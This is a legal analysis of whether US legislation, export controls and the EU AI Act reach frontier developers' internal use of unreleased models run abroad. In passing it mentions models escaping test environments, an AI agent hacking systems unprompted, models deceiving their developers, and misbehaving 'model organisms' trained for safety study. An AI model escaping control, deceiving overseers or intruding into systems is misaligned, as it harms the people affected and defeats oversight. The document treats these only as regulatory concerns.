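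**The SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft.** *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, wants companies to show due diligence before systems "go into wide use", which suggests a check at release. Jacobs, a Democrat, is also worried about models escaping from test environments, which can happen long before release. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text, so its definitions could either include or exclude models that have not been released.

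The Senate draft, as reported, deals more with release. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the draft would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. No text had been published by September 14. A power to block releases would not affect a model that stayed inside the company, but the duty of care might, if a tool built for the company's own staff counts as a product. On September 16, ARI and its co-signers asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

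### General laws that already apply

Some existing federal laws, unlike these bills, clearly state that they apply abroad. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, expressly includes computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. But its main offenses require intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. The law also applies only after someone has attempted or committed a crime, so it does not require a developer to assess a model beforehand.

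The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can act earlier. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 extended its authority to practices in foreign commerce that cause or are likely to cause "reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States". The Act also covers practices that involve material conduct in the United States, even if the victims are elsewhere. These provisions expire on September 30, 2027, unless Congress renews them.

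To treat internal use as unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Letting agents steal Americans' personal data from a site in Malaysia could easily meet this test. Running an untested model without an accident probably would not. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024, it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies about their investments and partnerships. It could use the same kind of order to ask developers where they run their internal models.

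Securities law offers another way to get information from companies that sell shares to the public. These companies must disclose important risks to their business, and their accounts generally include the subsidiaries they control. A listed parent that told investors its unreleased models never left the United States, while a subsidiary was running them in Malaysia, could be liable for a misleading statement if the difference mattered to investors. *Morrison* would help investors who bought the shares on an American exchange, because their transaction is domestic even though the misstated facts are in Malaysia.

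However, securities law is a poor substitute for a safety law. A company may not have to disclose a risk to the public if the risk to its own finances is small. Companies can also often avoid liability by saying nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a company's silence under the main rule against securities fraud unless that silence makes something else the company said misleading.

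### Staff in California, computers in Malaysia

In the remote-use case, the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries would probably cover the Malaysian workload. The act's text would not pass the first step of the test, but the conduct relevant to a reporting duty is reporting. As under SB 53, a San Francisco company's failure to file would happen at home. The AI Risk Evaluation Act's duty to hand over materials would work similarly. Even if the developer had moved a copy of the weights to Malaysia, its managers in the United States would be the ones refusing to provide them.

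An emergency order would be harder to classify because it regulates the use of the model itself. The government would argue that engineers use a model where they give it instructions, just as someone in San Francisco uses a website hosted in Ireland. The developer would reply that the model does its work in Malaysia, sometimes for hours after the last instruction. The government seems to have the better argument, since "internal use" in the bill is something the developer does, and the people acting for the developer here are in California. *Abitron* requires the relevant conduct, but not every machine involved, to be in the United States.

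The question would be harder to decide under the registration rule, which covers developing and "operating" a model, because a court might think that a company operates a model where the chips are. That reading would rarely help a developer in the remote-use case, because the rule covers a model developed "in part", and the developer's staff in California would almost certainly have done some of the development.

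The same reasoning would apply to a federal waiting period like the one Amodei has suggested. If Congress required developers to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and did not say where the rule applied, engineers in California who did so sooner would probably break the law even if both models ran in Malaysia.

### A foreign subsidiary with its own staff

In the foreign-affiliate case, the FRONTIER Act might not cover the model. A frontier model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce ordinarily means commerce with the United States. A subsidiary that used its model only for research in Malaysia could argue that the model did not meet this requirement. The government's best response would be to point to the results that the subsidiary sent to its parent, especially if the parent paid for them or used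 them to train its own models.

The government would also have to show which company was the developer. The bill uses SB 53's words, "initiated the training of", so the answer would again depend on whether the parent or the subsidiary had decided to train the model. If the subsidiary had, the presumption against extraterritoriality would be a serious obstacle.

Emergency orders would bind affiliates, but an affiliate can be an American company, so the word "affiliates" does not clearly show that the law applies abroad. The exemption in *Aramco* for foreigners working outside the states was a stronger clue, and the Court still found it insufficient. Prosecutors might instead cite *United States v. Bowman* (1922), in which the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of Americans who had plotted on a ship and in Brazil to defraud a shipping company owned by the US government. The Court reasoned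 that laws protecting the government from fraud would be much less useful if they stopped at the border. The Court left open whether the law applied to the one British defendant, and it is uncertain whether the same reasoning extends to an order meant to protect the public.

An order could also require the American parent to stop supplying the subsidiary with code, data and money. This would regulate what the parent did in the United States, and it might end the work in Malaysia without applying the statute there. It would be less effective against a subsidiary that already had the weights and could fund itself.

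Neither bill contains a rule like the one Congress added for job discrimination in 1991, which attributes a controlled foreign company's conduct to its American parent. As a result, the general laws would apply more clearly than either AI bill to a subsidiary that acts on its own. The FTC could act if the subsidiary's conduct was likely to injure consumers in the United States, and a listed parent could not mislead its shareholders about the subsidiary's work. But if the subsidiary ran a dangerous model without harming anyone, and the parent made no misleading statements about it, neither of these general laws would require the subsidiary to assess the model or tell the government about it.

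## Federal control over chips, model weights and money leaving the country

The bills before Congress would regulate what developers do with their models, but it is doubtful how far they would apply in Malaysia. The reach of export controls is much less doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict what leaves the United States and, in some cases, what people do with it afterward. The department's power is strongest at the time of export. Once a developer has lawfully put chips and weights in a Malaysian data center, the export rules place few limits on what the model does there.

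### When sending something abroad needs a license

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules. An export takes an item out of the United States, either physically or electronically. Moving the item on to another foreign country is a reexport, and giving it a new user or purpose within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. These rules apply even if the sender and the recipient work for the same company.

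Most exports don't need a license. Whether one does depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items and the destinations for which each one needs a license. An item that is not on the list can go to most countries without a license, but the exporter still has to check for forbidden recipients and uses.

Advanced AI chips are on the list. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, so a chip may travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. American rules still apply to it because of the "foreign direct product" rule, which covers certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rules also apply after the chip is sold. A Malaysian owner that sells it to a company in Singapore is making a reexport and may need permission from the US government.

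The bureau has long treated renting out chips differently from selling them. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software on an American server that foreigners use remotely but cannot download. On that view, a model running in Texas does not leave the country when an engineer in Dublin sends it a question.

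Running a model in Malaysia requires sending a copy of the weights to computers there, which is an export. The rules exempt encrypted files that a company only stores in most foreign countries, but a data center has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Even so, a developer can ordinarily send its own weights to its own data center in Malaysia without a license today, because the bureau's list no longer has an entry for model weights. The developer would need a license to send them to an embargoed country or a forbidden military user, or if the department had specifically told it to get one.

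### The rule that never took hold

The list had an entry for weights for almost two years. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule's worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and the weights of some models. The requirement covered "closed-weight" models, whose weights the developer has not published, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California and New York use. Close allies would have been largely exempt, but sending a copy of the weights to Malaysia could have required a license.

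The rule also limited where American cloud companies could put their chips. A company could get a general authorization to build data centers in most of the world without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries.

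These limits would have restricted training abroad far more than internal inference. A company with a million chips could still have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, 14 times as many as the inference site in the earlier calculation needs. The control on weights would have been a greater obstacle to internal inference abroad than the limits on chips.

Neither part took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditor. The text stayed in the regulations until the bureau formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026.

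### Two weeks in June

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department used a letter to control one company's model weights. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

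The regulations allow this kind of "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement only on the company that receives it and needs no public notice. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau later told a House committee that the letter had not needed a review by other agencies either.

The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by turning off both models for all users. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. Lutnick then withdrew the remaining controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

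For those two weeks, federal law restricted a developer's internal use of its own models without a new act of Congress, but the restriction depended on who was using the model. Under the export rules, an American engineer in San Francisco could have used Mythos to train its successor, because nothing was leaving the country. A British colleague in the same office on a work visa would have needed a license to use it, even for help with a spreadsheet.

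The letter was also hard to reconcile with the bureau's older advice on remote use. According to a post on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. The department withdrew the controls before any court had to decide. Sending the weights themselves to Malaysia would have been a much easier case for the government, because a file would have crossed the border.

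### The November rule on remote access

The rule that removed the entry for weights was mainly about Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new license requirements, which took effect on November 19.

The first applies to chips in any country. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if only the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. If a data center starts serving such a company later, its owner or operator may need a license for chips it already has.

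Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800. The limit equals about 760 H100s. A Chinese developer that rented the 5,000 chips in the earlier inference calculation would have more than six times the limit.

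An American developer could rent the same chips for its own use without triggering this requirement. The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of what the customer's model can do or whether anyone has assessed its risks.

The second requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts chips destined for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on December 1, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). They should at least show the government which American companies are receiving chips in Malaysia, though they don't cover the models that will run on those chips.

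The ultimate-parent test also avoids SB 53's difficulty with separate companies. Under the November rule, a San Francisco company's Malaysian subsidiary counts as American, which in this case helps it. The bureau uses the same logic to restrict Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May that requires a license for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, wherever those subsidiaries are located.

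The rules are stricter for some other countries. Sellers still need a license to send advanced chips to the UAE, whoever will use them. In November 2025, the department let G42 and a Saudi company each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. An American developer can generally send chips to Norway or Britain without a license.

### Could a developer leave altogether?

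*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a frontier developer from moving abroad and probably would. To escape American power completely, a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. If it rented computing power from an American cloud company, the government could still put pressure on it.

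Redwood thinks the president could block most of these transfers without Congress. The Commerce Department could change the export rules to keep the chips in the country. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve foreign banks, landlords or suppliers, so Redwood expects IEEPA could stop the company from moving its funds and weights abroad.

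The company also could not move abroad secretly. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions, and hundreds of employees would know about the plan. If it left its chips behind, it would struggle to buy new ones, because the US government could threaten chipmakers that depend on American equipment. Redwood concludes that a developer's threat to leave over regulation would not be credible.

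Critics of the essay pointed out that the federal government has been allowing chip sales to China and supporting data centers in the Middle East, which does not suggest that it is very determined to keep computing at home. Redwood replied that American companies profit from those sales and the government can stop them later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. This reply is persuasive for a company the size of OpenAI, but less so if projects and people move abroad gradually, because there might never be a single event for the president to react to.

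Redwood writes that moving the company's intellectual property would be illegal. A critic objected that no export restriction seems to cover model weights. The critic is right about the ordinary rules, but the June letter took effect immediately, so the lack of a rule today would give a departing company very little protection.

IEEPA is a less certain tool for controlling weights than Redwood suggests. Congress amended it to protect the export of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's first restrictions on TikTok partly because of that protection. A developer could argue that weights are information because they are a file of numbers. The government would answer that Congress was thinking of books and films, and it might well win. It could also avoid the dispute by using the export rules for weights and IEEPA only for money.

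Treasury rules on foreign investment are good precedent for using IEEPA to restrict money leaving the country. Since January 2025, they have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese chip and AI companies. They also require an American parent to take reasonable steps to stop its foreign subsidiaries from making investments that it could not make itself. Redwood argues that the court ruling against President Trump's IEEPA tariffs does not rule out a freeze, because a freeze is a prohibition rather than a tax. That seems correct, since the act expressly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions.

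### Staying put and moving some of the work

The developers in the four cases are staying in the United States and running some of their models abroad. Redwood expects that even a gradual move of staff and data centers would provoke a substantial backlash. So far, the government has done more to encourage American data centers abroad than to prevent them. The Commerce Department celebrated the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the November rule gives American companies easier access to Malaysia than their foreign competitors get.

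A developer that rents 5,000 chips already installed in Malaysia might not need permission for any part of this. It exports no chips, its weights are not on the list, and its engineers export little more than text when they send instructions from California. The president could try to block the rent payments under IEEPA, but he would have to explain what foreign threat they posed.

But this developer gains much less independence than one that leaves the country. The government can still send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Its executives live in the United States, and a willful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. If Redwood is right that frontier developers are stuck in the United States, Congress and California can expect to have a company they can enforce their laws against, but those laws would still have to cover its work abroad.

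### What a license condition could touch

The department can attach conditions to the licenses it issues. It could use those conditions to govern how a developer runs a model abroad, but only if some part of the arrangement requires a license.

In the remote-use case, the chips need a license if they are going to Abu Dhabi. If they are going to Malaysia or Norway, the department would have to change the rules or send a letter about the weights before it could require a license. It could then make the license conditional on secure storage, records of who used the model, or access for inspectors. These conditions would last as long as the license, so the department could use them to regulate months of internal use after the weights left the country.

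The foreign-affiliate case is harder if the subsidiary trains the model itself. The parent exports any code or know-how it sends, but the subsidiary produces the finished weights in Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule would have extended American control to some weights produced abroad, but the bureau removed that provision in November along with the rest of the rule. Chips are now the better means of control, because a chip license could limit what the subsidiary trains on them, much as the November rule limits whom a data center may serve. Results that the subsidiary sends back to the United States are imports, so they need no export license.

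The department has the least basis for controlling shared output. Staff in New York who use a model running in Texas are not exporting anything. Under the bureau's older advice, the same is probably true of staff in Dublin, though the June letter treated foreign employees' access as something the bureau could control. A document the model writes needs a license only if its contents do, as detailed instructions for making advanced chips might.

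The export rules apply from the day the weights leave the country, whether or not the developer later releases the model. This is an advantage over New York's act, which may not apply until release. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights, because the export rules generally don't cover published technology. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) makes the related point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A secret internal model is easier to control because one company holds every copy.

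### Safety conditions under a national security law

It is less clear whether the department could use a license to make a developer manage the risks of its own models. Congress wrote the 2018 act to keep other countries from getting militarily useful items and to support American foreign policy. A condition that the developer guard its weights against theft fits that purpose easily. A January 2026 rule already imposes similar conditions on sales of certain chips to China (Bureau of Industry and Security). Buyers must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves.

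A condition requiring the developer to test a model's ability to design weapons or attack computer networks before sending it to Malaysia would probably be lawful too, because those abilities affect how much harm a foreign government could do with a stolen copy. A condition meant to stop the model from deceiving its own developer would be easier to challenge. The department could argue that a model that escaped control in Malaysia would threaten American security. But the same model could escape in Texas, where no license applies, and a court might suspect that the government was using an export rule as a substitute for a domestic safety law that Congress had not passed.

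The June letters leave the question open. Lutnick eased the controls after finding "appropriate safeguards" against diversion, which concerns who obtains a model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic badly wanted its product back when it made this bargain, and nobody tested in court whether the department could have ordered the same commitments.

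Developers would have trouble bringing such a test. The 2018 act exempts the department's decisions from the usual public notice and comment and from ordinary judicial review. A developer could still make constitutional claims. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building protections into any licensing system anyway. The First Amendment argument seems weak for a developer that sends secret weights to its own computers, because people read source code to learn how a program works, while this developer doesn't want anyone else to see the weights.

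## When the EU AI Act covers internal use outside the Union

The EU AI Act mostly applies when an AI system, a model or the output of a system running elsewhere enters the European Union, whereas American export controls apply when something leaves the country. The Act expressly covers foreign companies, so a developer cannot rely on anything like the American presumption against extraterritoriality. But it has no provision on internal use like California's, and its definitions come from product safety law, which was not designed for tools that a company builds for its own use.

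In a May 2026 commentary on the Act, Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all. Little has happened since to settle it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July but did not change the provisions on this question. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so courts have had little time to interpret them. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with technical talks with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, so some of its answers may never become public.

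The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks. A system is what people use, usually a model combined with software, tools and permissions. For example, a coding agent that edits files is a system, and the weights it runs on are a model. The Act can cover a foreign company's system in several ways but its model in only one, and the duties on catastrophic risk apply to models.

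### Four routes for an AI system

Article 2 sets the scope of the EU AI Act. An internal system running outside the Union could fall under the Act in four ways, each with its own territorial wording.

| Route | Provisions | Territorial words |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a system into service | Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(11) | "for own use in the Union" |
| Placing a system on the market | Articles 2(1)(a), 3(9) and 3(10) | "on the Union market" |
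| Using a system as a deployer | Article 2(1)(b) | "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union" |
| Producing output | Article 2(1)(c) | "used in the Union" |

**Own use.** A provider, roughly the company that develops a system, puts the system into service by supplying it for first use, either to someone else or for its own use in the Union. Pistillo reads "supply" as making the system available, which would include a developer giving staff in its European offices access to an internal system. This seems right, because "own use" would mean very little if a company could not supply a system to itself.

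The meaning of "in the Union" is less clear when the user and the computers are in different places. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, treats a product as put into service when the end user first uses it within the Union. That suggests looking at where the user is. A company is using a system in the Union if its engineer in Dublin directs an agent on chips in Malaysia, but probably not if its engineer in San Francisco directs one on chips in Sweden. A regulator could still argue that a system is in use wherever it runs, much as New York could argue about where a model is "operating".

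Placing a system on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. Pistillo shows how this could cover internal use. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU law on deforestation includes use in a trader's own business in the term. On this combined reading, a developer could place a system on the market by giving it to its own European staff.

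But few people would say that a company had marketed a tool it refused to sell. This reading would also make placing on the market almost the same as putting into service, although the Act defines them separately and uses different territorial wording for each. Pistillo shares these doubts. The argument also adds little for AI systems, because putting into service for own use already covers nearly the same conduct.

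A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union wherever the provider is and wherever the system runs. An Irish subsidiary whose staff use its American parent's agent is clearly a deployer in the Union.

If the staff in Dublin work directly for the American company, the deployer is harder to identify. Pistillo suggests that the staff themselves could qualify, since the definition includes individuals. However, employees normally use a system under their employer's authority, so the company seems more likely to be the deployer. It would then matter whether its Dublin office gives the company a place of establishment in the Union. The office would probably be enough, since EU data protection law treats a branch as an establishment.

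The output route has the widest reach because the provider, the deployer and the computers can all be outside the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that uses an internal system abroad to speed up its AI research and shares the results with European staff, who use them. Outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a research report or code would count.

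Recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes this route as a way to stop companies from circumventing the Act. It refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which is narrower than Article 2's wording. A weekly report to the Dublin office would count, but a report that someone in California forwarded to Dublin by mistake might not.

The Act doesn't specify how direct the link must be between an AI system's output and its use in the Union for the output route to apply. Suppose an agent in Malaysia writes code, engineers in California build it into an app, and a customer in Berlin opens the app. If using the app counts as using the agent's output, the Act covers almost every coding agent at any software company with customers in the Union. A court might require a more direct link.

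### Only one route for a general-purpose model

For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the Union market. The own-use, deployer and output routes have no equivalent for models. This matters because the Act's strictest rules for frontier developers apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and the 100,000-chip site in the earlier calculation would pass it in about three days.

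On a strict reading, a model that stays inside the company is never placed on the market, so none of these rules apply to it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Under Recital 97, a model counts as marketed if its provider builds it into the provider's own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. An internal coding agent is a system with a model built in. If the developer opens the agent to staff in Dublin, it puts the system into service in the Union, and the model inside counts as marketed there.

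Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for covering internal models, because a developer has to give a model tools and permissions before it can do much useful work. He adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover a company's internal use of a narrow AI tool but not its internal use of the most capable models in the world.

The recital then exempts a provider from the duties on models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that screens job applicants affects their rights, so the exemption would not cover it even if the screening were not essential for providing a product or service.

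The next sentence of the recital may remove the exception for frontier developers, since it provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A regulator would point out that this sentence directly follows the exception and gives these models' potential for harm as the reason. A developer would reply that the exception applies "in any case" and that no obligation is "relevant" until the model is on the market. The regulator's reading fits the order of the sentences better, but it only removes the exception, and the model must still have reached the market in some way for the obligations to apply.

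EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but not to override them. Pistillo relies on this principle to dismiss Recital 109, which might otherwise exempt anyone who uses a model for scientific research. The same principle could weaken his argument, because Article 3 defines marketing as supply on the Union market, and Recital 97 extends that definition to a model that no outsider can obtain. He would answer that the recital only clarifies what counts as supply. A court would probably accept that answer for a model inside a system on sale, but is less certain to accept it for a system that only the developer's staff can use.

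### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) go further than the recital. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through downloads, cloud services or chatbots, and using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this.

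Recital 97 exempts internal use that is not essential. In its guidelines, the Commission concludes from this that essential internal use counts as placing the model on the market. That does not follow, because exempting some internal use does not mean that all other internal use places a model on the market. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the AI Office will probably apply them, so a developer that ignores them is taking a risk.

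This example also lacks the territorial words in most of the others. Read literally, it would cover a model in Malaysia that is essential to a service offered only to Malaysians. The Commission tells readers to interpret its examples in line with the Act's definitions, so the service presumably has to reach customers in the Union. Even with that limit, a model that runs in Malaysia and is used only by staff in California could count as marketed in the Union if the company's European service depends on it.

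### Is building the next model "essential"?

Researchers worry most about the use of models to build more capable ones. Whether this is an essential process is open to interpretation, and the guidelines do not discuss it.

The argument that internal use is essential to providing a product starts with how much work models now do at companies such as OpenAI, where research agents run for more hours than people work. A company that sells models and uses models to build them might be unable to provide its next product without this work. The argument is most convincing when an internal model writes the new model's training data or scores its attempts during reinforcement learning, because the internal model's output then goes directly into the product, which would be different without it.

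On the other side, the recital refers to "providing" a product, which suggests serving current customers rather than developing future products. A chatbot would keep working if the developer's research agents stopped. Developers also built earlier models without agents, so the agents may be very useful without being essential. And if any work that might eventually improve a product counted as essential to providing it, the exception would cover almost nothing a company does.

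Whether an AI's work is essential probably depends on the task. Maintaining the servers behind a European service seems essential, while trying out speculative research ideas does not. Writing training data for a model that the company has scheduled for release in Europe falls between these, but seems closer to essential. The argument that AI isn't essential because people could do the work will also weaken if companies stop employing enough people to do it.

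A developer that also keeps the successor models internal has a better argument that developing them is not essential to providing a product to third parties, because there is no such product. It could use one internal model to build the next for several generations, and the Commission's example might not apply until one of them contributed to something on sale. This would be strange, since a long series of unreleased models is a greater concern than a single one.

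### The exclusion for scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if a developer created them and put them into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because the exclusion covers output, the Act would not apply to these systems even if their output were used in the Union.

Pistillo thinks the Act's exclusion for scientific research is narrow, although a frontier developer could argue that it covers AI research. The exclusion applies only if the developer built the system or model specifically for research and uses it for nothing else, so a general-purpose model that also writes product code or helps the legal department would not qualify. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and the Act covers a system for product-oriented research once the developer puts it into service.

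The Act does not define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance per year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, scientific AI research would be small-scale, controlled and not aimed at improving a product.

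One of his examples is "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behavior safely. Another is OpenAI's work on models with a GPT-2-like architecture, in which researchers forced most of the weights to zero to make the computations easier to follow. Patching weaknesses in current systems or getting more computation out of each chip would be product-oriented.

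Pistillo recognizes problems with the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific, but it isn't small. EU data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, which would suit AI companies much better than REACH does. Purpose is also an unreliable test, because a new learning method that starts as basic research may end up in the next commercial model.

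Even under a generous definition of science, a frontier developer would have difficulty meeting the "sole" purpose requirement, because it uses its best models for many things. But the exclusion covers systems "or" models, and Pistillo considers it unsettled how the exclusion applies when a developer puts a general-purpose model inside a system built only for research. If the system qualified by itself, a developer could run its research agents in a separate system and claim the exclusion for that system. The regulator would answer that research on the next commercial model is still product-oriented.

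### The exclusion for work before release

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer markets it or puts it into service. Pistillo emphasizes that the exclusion concerns work done on a model, not work done by it. If an agent helps train its successor, the exclusion may cover training the successor, but it does not cover using the agent. He leaves open whether the exclusion extends to every stage of training, from early planning to the final adjustments.

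A developer's best reply is that early internal use is a form of testing. Anthropic has said it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training "for provisional internal use and evaluation". If engineers use a snapshot for real work and report its faults, the company could describe the whole period as testing.

Pistillo argues that the exclusion ends when the developer puts a system into service, even if only its own staff can use it. This assumes that internal use counts as putting into service, which is disputed. The regulator has some support in Article 2(8), which does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, defined in the Act as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation. It is hard to describe an agent editing the company's actual code as a simulation, or as a test once hundreds of staff rely on it for their daily work.

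### What a covered system owes

A developer covered by the Act can still have very few obligations. If the Act covers an internal coding agent only as a system, the developer must not use it for prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation, and must support AI literacy among its staff. Under the July amendments, the developer does not have to guarantee that any staff member reaches a particular level of literacy.

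Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a way that computers can detect. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It is unclear how far the marking requirement applies to material that only the developer's staff see.

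The Act imposes much heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management and human oversight. A tool that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent would not. The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

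Article 55 covers what these rules don't require a developer to test, such as whether its coding agent could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The last duty could require better security at a data center in Malaysia, whereas the California and New York laws mostly require developers to produce documents and reports. These duties have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not defer them.

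A developer owes the Article 55 duties only for a model that it has placed on the market or that counts as marketed under Recital 97 or the guidelines. The deployer and output routes alone do not make a model count as marketed. For example, if staff in Dublin only read what an agent in Malaysia has written, the Act may cover the agent as a system. But the developer has not put that system into service in the Union, so the model inside it does not count as marketed.

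The Omnibus offers weak evidence that the Act covers internal use. It gives the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems built on a model from the same company or group. This authority extends to a system's deployers only if they are also its provider or belong to the same "undertaking" as the provider, an EU term for a single economic unit that can include a parent and its subsidiaries. Lawmakers evidently expected companies to deploy their own systems. But a company can deploy a system that it also sells, so the provision does not prove that the Act covers systems used only internally.

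### The months before a European release

If a developer later releases its model in the Union, it has clearly placed the model on the market. It is less clear whether the developer had any obligations under the Act during the earlier months of internal use abroad.

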